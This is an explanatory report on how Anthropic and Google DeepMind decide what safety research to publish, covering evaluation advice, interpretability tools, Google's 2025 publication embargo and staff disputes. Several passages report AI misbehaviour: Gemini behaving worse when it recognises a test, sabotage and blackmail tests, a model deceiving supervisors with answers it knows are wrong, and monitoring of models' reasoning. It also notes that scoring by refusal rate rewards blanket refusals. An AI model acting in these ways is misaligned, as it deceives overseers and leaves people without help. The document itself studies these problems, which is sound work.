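Outside researchers cannot repeat another experiment because it used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that exists only inside Anthropic. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, create training data to correct that early version. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

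### The constitution and the advice on testing

Anthropic also publishes the constitution it uses in training Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. The 2023 version was mainly a list of principles. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a much longer text that explains the reasons behind them, and gave up its copyright so that anyone could reuse it. The text covers the company's general-purpose models but not all of its specialised ones.

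Because Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, outsiders can compare a troubling answer from Claude with it and judge whether the training failed or Anthropic intended something they disagree with. They can't reproduce the training from the constitution alone, because they would also need the examples Anthropic trains on and the details of how it uses them.

In November 2026 Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which gives recommendations from the company's own experience with safety tests. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on "a set of evals someone built". A badly designed test can therefore make an unsafe model look safe.

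One common mistake in safety testing is to score models by how often they refuse. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people who need help. Tests that ask a single question can also miss harm that develops over a conversation. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner. Anthropic recommends simulating the whole conversation and failing the model if it responds badly at any point.

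Anthropic also warns that AI models used as judges may favour models from the same company. This warning partly applies to its own August paper. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and judged the open-ended audits of training methods that Claude had devised, although the answers it judged came from other developers' models.

The 2023 policy explains why Anthropic would publish this advice, which helps other developers test their models and reveals little about how to build one. But the advice also gives readers grounds to question Anthropic's own claims about Claude's safety. Readers can apply some of it themselves, since anyone with ordinary access to Claude can test how it behaves in conversation.

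### What Anthropic keeps private

Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model. It doesn't say how many parameters the models have, and it describes their training data only in general terms. Even its interpretability papers leave out basic facts about the models they study. For example, Gurnee and colleagues number Claude's layers on a scale from 0 to 100, so readers can treat the numbers as percentages but can't learn how many layers the model has.

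The 2023 policy accounts for most of this secrecy. Details of a model's size, data and design would help competitors build better models, and the weights would give them the model itself. Anthropic also protects the weights because anyone who had them could try to remove Claude's safeguards.

The policy doesn't explain why Anthropic keeps most of its alignment training private. The company appeared willing to publish alignment research, which includes this training, but other developers can't look up exactly how it trained Opus 4.8 to behave well. Chen and colleagues use the results of that training as a baseline but don't describe how it was done.

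Anthropic does publish new ideas for alignment training. For example, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. The model then behaved less dishonestly during the tasks themselves. But an experimental technique is less valuable to a competitor than the complete procedure behind a successful product. Anthropic most likely keeps that procedure back because alignment training is part of what customers pay for, and the 2023 statement left open how Anthropic would handle such work.

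Anthropic has also released the software for automated researchers, which it might have kept private under a strict reading of the policy. The software repeatedly proposes a training method, tests it and builds on whatever raises the score. Someone could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming and use it to search for ways to make models more capable. The release probably helped other large developers very little, since they could build similar software themselves, but it may have helped smaller groups more. Anthropic doesn't discuss this use in its summary of the study, so readers can't tell how it weighed the risk.

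### Figures on AI doing AI research

If AI systems begin to do much of the work of improving AI, progress could become faster and harder for governments to follow. Anthropic could help by publishing figures on how much research its models do, without revealing how they do it. The usefulness of these figures depends on whether people outside Anthropic can interpret them.

In the experiment on Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for Tülu 3, an open-weight model, and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Readers can check the last two figures because the developers of both models published them.

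Anthropic adds that the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its own production alignment procedure, but doesn't explain in the summary what the ratio measures. If it counts training examples, the production procedure would use more than 30 million. The comparison also favors the agent, because the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training and the production procedure presumably has to deal with many problems besides the ten in the audit. Publishing the ratio gives competitors few clues about Anthropic's methods, but also gives the public little reliable information.

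The company has also published less flattering results. In August 2026 it introduced a benchmark for how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Kumari reports that the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. This result and the August study together suggest that the agents were much better at improving a score than at deciding which research was worth doing. That finding is useful to the public and doesn't explain how to build a stronger model.

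A figure can affect competitors even if it reveals no method. Chen and colleagues report paying about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to a human researcher. Another company might see that difference as a reason to invest in automating its own research, including research on capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 worry about demonstrating what its models can do therefore applies to these figures too, though the public has a much stronger interest in knowing them than in seeing most product demonstrations.

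### Safety work left unpublished

Outsiders know about some of the safety material Anthropic has withheld, mainly because Anthropic published the rest of the document. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI automating AI research, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR read a version with five passages that Anthropic removed from the public one, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also has redactions.

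Joseph and Olah have both described limits on what Anthropic publishes, but neither named a whole study that it had delayed or suppressed.

Such a study would be much harder to notice than a redacted passage, because no public version would exist. The researchers who wrote it would usually have to keep it confidential, and readers can't tell a paper that the company blocked from one that the researchers never finished. A lack of known examples would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic publishes all its important safety research.

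In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing "rather alarming" information in the August report that it didn't have to disclose. But his favourable view presumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's access lets it partly check that presumption for the documents it reviews, but not for Anthropic's decisions about which research papers to publish.

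## Google DeepMind's stated safety approach and its published safety work

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have a public rule like Anthropic's about which research to publish or withhold. It has described its approach to safety at length, but it discusses sharing research only in scattered remarks and commits to little in them. Its safety researchers have been more specific, and have openly reported some of their own failures.

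### What the company says about sharing

Google DeepMind's fullest statement dates from October 2023. Before its AI Safety Summit, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies, and Google DeepMind (2023) included a section on "Model Reporting and Information Sharing" in its response. The company agreed that sharing information about models' capabilities and risks was "critical to enable their responsible use", and said it took part in research conferences to "share knowledge that enables others to build responsibly".

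As evidence, the company noted that Google and Google DeepMind had together produced the largest share of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022, and that its AlphaFold paper had been cited 14,000 times. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and is not a safety method. Anthropic had distinguished safety research from capability research earlier that year, but Google DeepMind presented shared knowledge in general as a prerequisite for making AI safe. It added that people in the field were still discussing what to share with whom, and that some information might be more suitable for internal use, but it didn't say how it would decide what to share.

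Later statements are no more precise. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) endorsed an "open, iterative, and collaborative approach" to setting standards for safety tests. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, published that April, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) described two internal councils that help review the company's research and projects against Google's AI Principles. They didn't say whether either council decides what researchers may publish.

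Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers disclosure, mostly to governments. It defines "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company takes precautions. One level concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model reaches a level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. The company "may also consider" informing other organisations.

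An outsider would find it hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken this policy, because the company itself judges whether a model has reached the level and whether the risk remains unmitigated, and even then it only "aims" to share. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes several changes in the 2026 version but criticises its "limited external accountability".

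The safety team had already conceded much of this about the framework's first version. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, agreed with critics that it "doesn't include commitments" and said the science was too young for them. They argued that what mattered was "whether the work is actually done". That is a reasonable standard, but outsiders can apply it only if the company publishes enough of the work. The team was also proud of "setting the bar on transparency around evaluations", a claim that became harder to defend after the company was late to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

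Google DeepMind has a strong reason to share safety methods. It says in the framework that some precautions would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted them, since an attacker could otherwise use a less protected model. Anthropic hopes to spread safe training methods for a similar reason. Either company could share its methods through private briefings.

### The April 2025 safety plan

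Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). For this purpose they had in mind a system that equals or beats 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. The paper, which is more than 100 pages long, sorts the possible harms into four areas:

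- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, for example by having it help attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. It might give its human supervisors a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
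- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it.

The areas can overlap, but each needs a different defence. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and think structural risks often require new norms or institutions, so they concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

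To prevent misuse, the company first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, limit who has access to it and protect its weights from theft. Testers then try to get past these protections, sometimes with advantages a real attacker wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of how the protections work.

The plan against misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals, which is difficult once people can no longer tell whether its answers are good. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help judge them, for example by having two copies of a model debate. The second assumes the training may have failed, so the developer treats the model like an "untrusted insider", restricts what it can access, and has other AI systems monitor it.

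Publishing this plan lets outsiders examine its assumptions without access to the company's models. For example, Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually. If that is right, the company could test its defences on each generation of models before the next one arrives. Someone who expects such a jump has a clear reason to think the plan will fail.

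Outsiders can also see what the plan leaves out. Shah and colleagues don't cover governance, which they call "equally if not more important" than the technical work, and they postpone addressing the new risks that superintelligence might bring. They also say they put much more emphasis than an earlier Anthropic approach did on monitoring, security and training that holds up in unfamiliar situations.

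The published plan is less useful for holding Google DeepMind to account, because Shah and colleagues call it a "research agenda" and expect it to change. Dropping part of it wouldn't break a promise. Still, the company took some risk in describing so plainly how its own products might act against their users. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, praised it in his newsletter Import AI (2025) for "being honest about the challenge of misalignment". He was puzzled that such worrying statements from AI companies didn't attract more attention, and noted that some people dismissed them as marketing.

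### Gemma Scope

Google makes two main families of language models. Gemini, the leading commercial family, has private weights. Gemma models are smaller, and anyone can download their weights. Google DeepMind's largest contribution to outside safety research is a set of tools for studying Gemma's internal workings.

The tools are mostly sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which tackle the same problem as Anthropic's transcoder: single units respond to many unrelated things. One suspected cause is "superposition". A model may need to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units in overlapping patterns. An SAE tries to separate the patterns again:

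1. Researchers run text through the language model and record its activity at one layer. This gives a list of numbers, x.
2. The SAE's encoder converts x into a much longer list, c. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the basic formula as c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are numbers set by training and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero.
3. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activity from the longer list: x̂ = Dc + b′. Each column of D is a pattern of activity, and each entry in c determines how much of that pattern to add.
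4. Training adjusts M, D, b and b′ so that x̂ is close to x, while penalising the SAE for using many non-zero entries in c. In simplified form, it minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Researchers examine the texts that produce a high value for a particular entry, and try to work out which concept it represents.

If training goes well, each piece of text activates only a few entries, many of which have a recognisable meaning. One might respond to legal language and another to French place names. The SAEs in Gemma Scope use a variant called JumpReLU, which also sets an entry to zero if it falls below a threshold learned in training.

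Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, said the high cost of training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every layer of a model had limited research outside industry, and they released a large set of trained SAEs. The safety team chose Gemma 2 because it was small enough for academics to use fairly easily, yet large enough to behave in interesting ways. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the work to the next generation of models.

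| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |
| All layers covered | 2 and 9 billion parameters | 270 million, and 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Some layers covered | 27 billion parameters | None |
| Tools | SAEs | SAEs, skip-transcoders and tools that span several layers |
| Versions trained to follow instructions | 9 billion parameters only | A matching version of every SAE |

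A skip-transcoder imitates the computation that part of a model performs, while a sparse autoencoder only describes the model's activity at one point. Researchers can use the tools that span several layers to trace a chain of steps, much as Anthropic did for Claude with its cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic kept that transcoder private, but anyone can download Google's tools and the models they describe. Neuronpedia also hosts a demonstration.

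Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in the hope that researchers would use it to find better defences against problems such as jailbreaks and sycophancy. The release probably did the company little commercial harm, since it reveals almost nothing about how Google builds Gemini. The company mainly gave away computation that universities would struggle to afford.

### A negative result

The year after the first Gemma Scope, the same team reported that SAEs had done badly on a practical safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They cared most about how well a detector would work on prompts unlike those in its training data, because people who want to misuse a model won't limit themselves to requests the developer has already seen.

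They compared detectors that used SAEs with a much simpler method called a linear probe. A probe takes the model's activity x, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w·x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. An SAE-based detector takes the list c as input instead. The entries in c are supposed to represent meaningful concepts, so researchers hoped this detector would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

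The SAEs did worse than the linear probes, which Smith and colleagues called "really good and cheap". A likely reason is that an SAE never rebuilds the model's activity perfectly, so it can lose information that the probe would have used. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which tested SAEs on further tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, and found that simpler methods matched them. Two of the Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, co-authored the paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of the group recalled that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with. They had "really wanted SAEs to win", but decided that "a rigorous negative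 is still an important contribution".

A later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with known underlying features. Three of the four types of SAE tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This suggests a deeper problem: an SAE can rebuild a model's activity fairly well without finding the concepts the model uses.

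SAEs may still be useful for other purposes. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are weak at acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind but good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. Harmful intent is a concept chosen in advance, so the result from Smith and colleagues is compatible with this view. The view would also explain why Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 after losing some of its enthusiasm for SAEs. McDougall and colleagues said they were responding to a "surge of recent work" by people using the tools to study how models behave.

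A published failure is informative about a company's attitude to publishing because failures are easy to hide. If a company released only its successes, readers couldn't tell how often its methods failed. The team also had a reason not to publish this result. It had designed two new kinds of SAE and released a large collection of SAEs for others to use, and reporting that a simpler method did better made that work look less valuable.

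The report also saved other researchers from repeating the work. Smith and colleagues didn't think the material suited a formal paper, but posted it informally because others might benefit. However, disappointing results from a research tool don't make a product look bad. A report that one of Gemini's own safeguards had failed would be stronger evidence that the company publishes results that could hurt it commercially.

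Shah and colleagues reported other disappointing results in their 2024 summary. They said that a study of how models recall facts had missed its main goal, and that outsiders had used one of the team's interpretability tools less than the team had hoped. They also reported poor results for debate. On tasks where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, judges did much worse with a debate than when they could see the information themselves. On other tasks, weak AI judges did no better with a debate than without one.

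### Newer work on Gemma and Gemini

Shah and Farquhar (2026) cover nearly two years of the team's research in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They say the team now concentrates more on "landing things in production", which means getting safety methods into the systems Google runs.

Much of the research concerns chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Many researchers had doubted that this text reliably reflects a model's reasoning. The team argued that its reliability depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may be misleading. On a hard problem, it needs the text to keep track of its steps, so the relevant information should be there for a monitor to find. The team published experiments supporting this argument.

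The argument could fail for new kinds of model that do more of their reasoning internally. The team therefore proposed a measure, "opaque serial depth", to judge how far the argument still applies to a new design. It used these ideas to study the model DiffusionGemma. The team has also published a roadmap for controlling AI systems if their reasoning becomes unreadable.

The team has also published safety work on Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* presents lessons from using probes, the kind of method that had outperformed SAEs, to protect a commercial model against misuse. The team has also published some of its work on how training affects Gemini's safety, including an analysis of why simple filters on the training data fail. Anthropic keeps most of the comparable work on Claude private.

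In another study, the team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as a measure of its strategic ability. Anthropic's blackmail test had suggested that Claude behaved better when it recognised a test. Recognising a test can apparently make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

The team's auditing tool, Gram, tests for a tendency to sabotage. Google DeepMind's researchers adapted it from Petri, a safety tool that Anthropic had released. Their use of a competitor's published work is a better answer to Matuschak's question about rival laboratories than a joint article would be.

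Outsiders can repeat much of the work on Gemma because they can download the models, record their internal activity and retrain them. They can only ask Gemini questions and study its answers, so they can't build a probe, which requires the model's internal activity. They also can't check a claim about training without the training data. One of the team's sabotage tests uses real situations from deployment, which outsiders can't recreate.

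The results that matter most to the public are therefore the hardest to check. If the team continues to move towards production, more of its research will probably be about Gemini, and readers will have to take more of it on trust. Some outside bodies see more of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, worked with the team on the practical problems of monitoring deployed advanced AI systems.

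### What the team says it hasn't published

Shah and Farquhar say that most of the team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished, and that its recent experiments on debate haven't appeared "yet". They are more specific than Anthropic's Joseph and Olah, who described limits on publication only in general terms, but they don't report what the unpublished work found. They also don't explain why it is unpublished, or say whether the tighter review of papers that the press reported in 2025 had any effect.

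Secrecy about safeguards is understandable, because publishing the details could help people get around them. The unpublished debate experiments are a greater loss to outsiders. Debate is one of the main ways the 2025 plan proposes to supervise systems that people can no longer judge unaided, and the team's last detailed results, from 2024, were discouraging. Most of the team's work on this kind of oversight has since gone into further experiments, but readers can't tell whether debate now works any better.

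## Google DeepMind's tighter review of papers, reported in 2025

On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish their work. The company doesn't appear to have published its rules for reviewing papers, so outsiders know about the change mainly from unnamed staff who spoke to the newspaper.

### What the staff described

The newspaper spoke to seven current and former research scientists, but it didn't attribute every claim to all seven. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the article's opening, which contains most of the numbers below.

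| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish | Seven current and former research scientists |
| The company was most reluctant to share papers that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models | Three former researchers |
| Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
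| "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months | Unnamed people familiar with the policies |
| Google would not now release a paper like the one on transformers | One current researcher |
| The company had come to care more about products than about publishing for the public good | One former researcher |
| The company had blocked particular papers about Gemini and ChatGPT | Unnamed researchers |

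The claim with the most support, that papers became "harder to publish", is also the vaguest, since it could mean a few weeks of paperwork or an outright ban. Fewer people spoke about the company's motives. Some of the seven had already left the company, possibly because they disliked the changes.

The embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says it delayed papers by up to six months, and that Google DeepMind blocked some other papers entirely. Nobody has publicly explained what made a paper "strategic" or who decided.

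Requiring several people's approval can block many papers even if nobody is especially strict. For example, if a paper needed four people's approval and each independently approved 90% of papers, only about 66% would get through (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Researchers might also drop a paper if they expected a long argument over it.

Google had a commercial reason to be more careful about what it published. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the design for the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most modern language models. Google used transformers to improve its search engine, but OpenAI also used them to build the GPT models and then ChatGPT. Márquez recalls in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that ChatGPT took Google by surprise. Investors worried that Google had lost its early lead, partly to OpenAI.

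Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). According to ITdaily, the company also said it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a shorter summary, reports that the company also mentioned balancing research against strategic and competitive interests. None of these accounts includes a denial of the embargo or the extra approvals.

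### How the rules compare with Anthropic's policy

In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian company that makes AI tools for scientists, called the change "the end of an era of openness and collaboration in AI research". She doubted that Google DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But the reported embargo concerned generative AI, not tools for biology, and would more clearly have delayed the transformer paper than AlphaFold.

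Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing capability research is stricter than a six-month embargo. It drew less criticism, probably because Anthropic had never been known for publishing its best methods, while Google DeepMind had recruited many of its scientists through its reputation for doing so.

The two companies' reasons matter more than the length of the delay. Anthropic's wish not to speed up AI progress gives it a reason to withhold a safety paper only if the paper would speed up that progress. The staff who spoke to the Financial Times said Google DeepMind was protecting its competitive position. A company with that motive might withhold a safety paper that contained a valuable method or made its product look bad.

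In the published summaries of its reply, Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have tightened its rules to stop its improvements in algorithms from spreading, although it could have defended an embargo on those safety grounds. Rohin Shah, who leads its work on AGI safety and alignment, touched on this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google. He said that stopping such improvements from spreading too far might be a high priority for companies, but he was fairly uncertain about this.

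### The disputed paper on ChatGPT

Two of the papers that staff said the company had blocked were close to safety research. According to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an Arabic summary of the report, one found that Gemini was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other revealed security weaknesses in ChatGPT. The company reportedly feared that people would see the second paper as an attack on OpenAI.

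A person close to Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company didn't block papers on security weaknesses. The person said it followed a policy of responsible disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw and giving it a chance to fix the flaw before publishing. This person was unnamed and not a spokesperson, so both sides of the dispute are anonymous.

Google DeepMind's researchers had published work of this kind before. In November 2023, Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at the company, and colleagues there and at several universities published a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT, about three months after telling OpenAI about it. A general policy of publishing such papers is therefore believable, but the company could still have made an exception.

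The two accounts could also describe different stages of the same process. If the researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI and OpenAI needed time to fix it, managers at DeepMind might have told the researchers to wait. If the researchers doubted they would ever get permission, they would say the company had blocked the paper, while a manager would say it was following the disclosure policy. If several people had to approve the paper, it might also have stalled without anyone formally rejecting it.

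However, responsible disclosure can't fully explain the reported decision. It is a reason to wait until the flaw is repaired, but after that it is normally a reason to publish, so that other developers can check their own systems for the same flaw. A repair wouldn't remove the worry that a paper will look hostile. If the company refused to publish because of that worry, it was protecting its relations with a rival or its own image.

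Neither side has said publicly when the researchers told OpenAI about the weakness, whether OpenAI fixed it, or whether the paper later appeared in some form. These details would help outsiders judge the dispute. The staff's account is plausible, mainly because the fear of looking hostile is an oddly specific motive to invent, but one anonymous account of one paper is weak evidence of a general practice.

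A company that published its rivals' faults and hid its own would seem to be using research as advertising. Blocking both papers, as staff alleged Google DeepMind did, would have been more even-handed, but people choosing between Gemini and ChatGPT would have learned less about the safety of either.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google had faced a similar dispute in 2020, when DeepMind was still a separate laboratory. That year Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its ordinary checks on research papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before working on certain subjects, such as analysing faces or classifying people by race, gender or political affiliation. In December, Reuters reported that Google had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. A manager had told researchers writing a paper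 on content recommendation systems to "strike a positive tone".

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had left the company a few weeks earlier. She had helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost and the biases they learn from their training data. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying. Google then said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper overlooked relevant work and that its authors had submitted it for review too late. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by moving files out of the company.

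The paper appeared in March 2021 anyway. It had co-authors at the University of Washington, whom Google couldn't order to withdraw it. When a company's researchers work with a university, someone outside the company may be able to publish a result or at least reveal that it exists, a protection that papers written entirely by employees lack.

After the dispute, managers at Google Research promised staff a clearer process by the middle of 2021. According to a recording that Reuters heard, they planned a questionnaire to help researchers judge a project's risks, and said most papers wouldn't need extra review. This would have made the process more predictable, but the company would still have decided whether to publish research that criticised its products.

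The disputes of 2020 and 2025 both involved papers that could embarrass Google. The main difference is that by 2025 the company also had a leading language model to protect, and could lose money by publishing a good idea as well as an unwelcome finding. ITdaily traces the later policy change to DeepMind's merger with Google Brain.

### Whether the rules affect safety papers

Nobody at Google DeepMind has said publicly whether the embargo covers alignment research. Most alignment research is now about language models, and therefore generative AI, so a reviewer could call some of it strategic. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions would help both safety and sales. A reviewer would find it much easier to approve tools such as Gemma Scope, which researchers use to study small open-weight models.

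Carlini gives the best on-the-record account of how the review process affected research close to safety. He announced his departure in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), about four weeks before the Financial Times article, after seven years working on security and privacy at Google Brain and then Google DeepMind. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and he blamed the leadership, not his colleagues or immediate managers.

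Carlini objected partly to how the company wanted papers written. He thought scientists should write for other scientists, without promotional language or the cautious phrasing of a legal document. If reviewers ask for changes of this kind, a paper can come out on time but give a weaker account of its findings, which an outsider couldn't detect by counting papers.

Carlini chose not to describe particular cases, which makes his account harder to check. He was leaving for Anthropic, a competitor, though he had little to gain by criticising a company whose staff he praised warmly. He believed Anthropic shared his view that security research should be public and that work on training the best models needn't be. But he had not yet worked there, and he acknowledged that he might have received assurances that other researchers wouldn't get.

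Shah, who works on the safety team, gave a more favourable view in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Wiblin says the interview took place on 4 December 2025, eight months after the newspaper's report. Shah said Google DeepMind had published more about its methods for testing models than most other companies had, and that he wanted to continue publishing papers "where we can".

Shah also gave reasons for withholding work that are unrelated to Gemini's reputation. Some results from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would be dangerous to share. A test may also be good enough to guide the company's decisions well before it is reliable enough for a paper, and the team may expect to change it soon. As head of the team, Shah is unlikely to criticise the company's rules as freely as someone who has resigned. But these reasons are sensible and probably explain some of the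 gaps in what the team publishes.

The team has continued to publish. It released its long plan for AGI safety on 2 April 2025, the day after the Financial Times article, and Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) covered the plan the same day it was released. The team must have finished most of the plan before the Financial Times article appeared, so its release was not a response to the criticism. Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2 and papers on monitoring models' reasoning, and reported that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test.

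These papers are good evidence that the rules didn't stop the company from publishing safety research, and the finding about Gemini suggests that it sometimes publishes unflattering results. But the three former researchers had said the company was reluctant to make Gemini look bad compared with other models. A study of Gemini alone doesn't show whether the company would publish such a comparison.

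Continued publication also can't show that the company withheld nothing, because a company can publish more papers while withholding a larger share of its work. For example, a team might finish 40 papers one year and publish 30, then finish 60 the next year and publish 36. It would publish a fifth more papers, but the share it published would fall from 75% to 60%. The withheld papers may also be the most important ones, if reviewers object most to results that have commercial value or reflect badly on the product.

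Carlini's own record shows how this can mislead people. He acknowledged that to outsiders he seemed to be "publishing just fine", but said he had managed it only by forcing his papers through, regardless of the rules. A less senior researcher might not have dared, and readers would then never have heard of the paper.

An embargo is especially hard to detect from outside, because a delayed paper looks like any other once it appears. A six-month delay is mainly an annoyance to the authors for most research, since someone else may publish first and get the credit, but delaying a safety method can be more serious because other developers may release models in the meantime without knowing about the method.

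### Reorganisation in 2026

On 29 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had broken up its AlphaFold team and reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some had moved to Gemini and others to subjects such as enzyme design and nuclear fusion. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research, said that for nine years the company's strategy had been to take on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, but that it "has evolved". The company was now also building general systems based on Gemini to help scientists.

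A week later, Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), employees describe this as a loss of independence. Google disputed that and said Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and "research autonomy". It didn't say whether this autonomy includes deciding what to publish.

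According to Insider.gr's *Google*, the Financial Times saw the new structure as a move from a culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products. Kavukcuoglu now both runs the laboratory and leads the development of Gemini 4, its main commercial model. That might make him more cautious about papers on Gemini, though nobody has reported what part, if any, he plays in publication review.

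Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have announced any change to the 2025 rules since the reorganisation. But the same rules could now affect more research and make the company less open. When a scientist moves from protein research to Gemini, their next paper is much more likely to be about generative AI, and so fall under the embargo.

The rules may also have led some researchers to leave. An anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer". Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

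Publication rules are unlikely to be the main cause, however. Current and former employees told Nolan about large pay offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies that were about to go public. Anthropic was the most popular destination, taking 25% of those who left in the previous year, and it publishes even less of its capability research. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish new model designs would have had little reason to go there.

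Other companies were also becoming more secretive. Meta has added review at FAIR since 2025. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies keeping research private that they might once have shared, and listed this as one of the things slowing AI down. In September 2026, Hassabis supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Wanting to slow AI development might be a reason to welcome some secrecy about capability research, but not about safety research.

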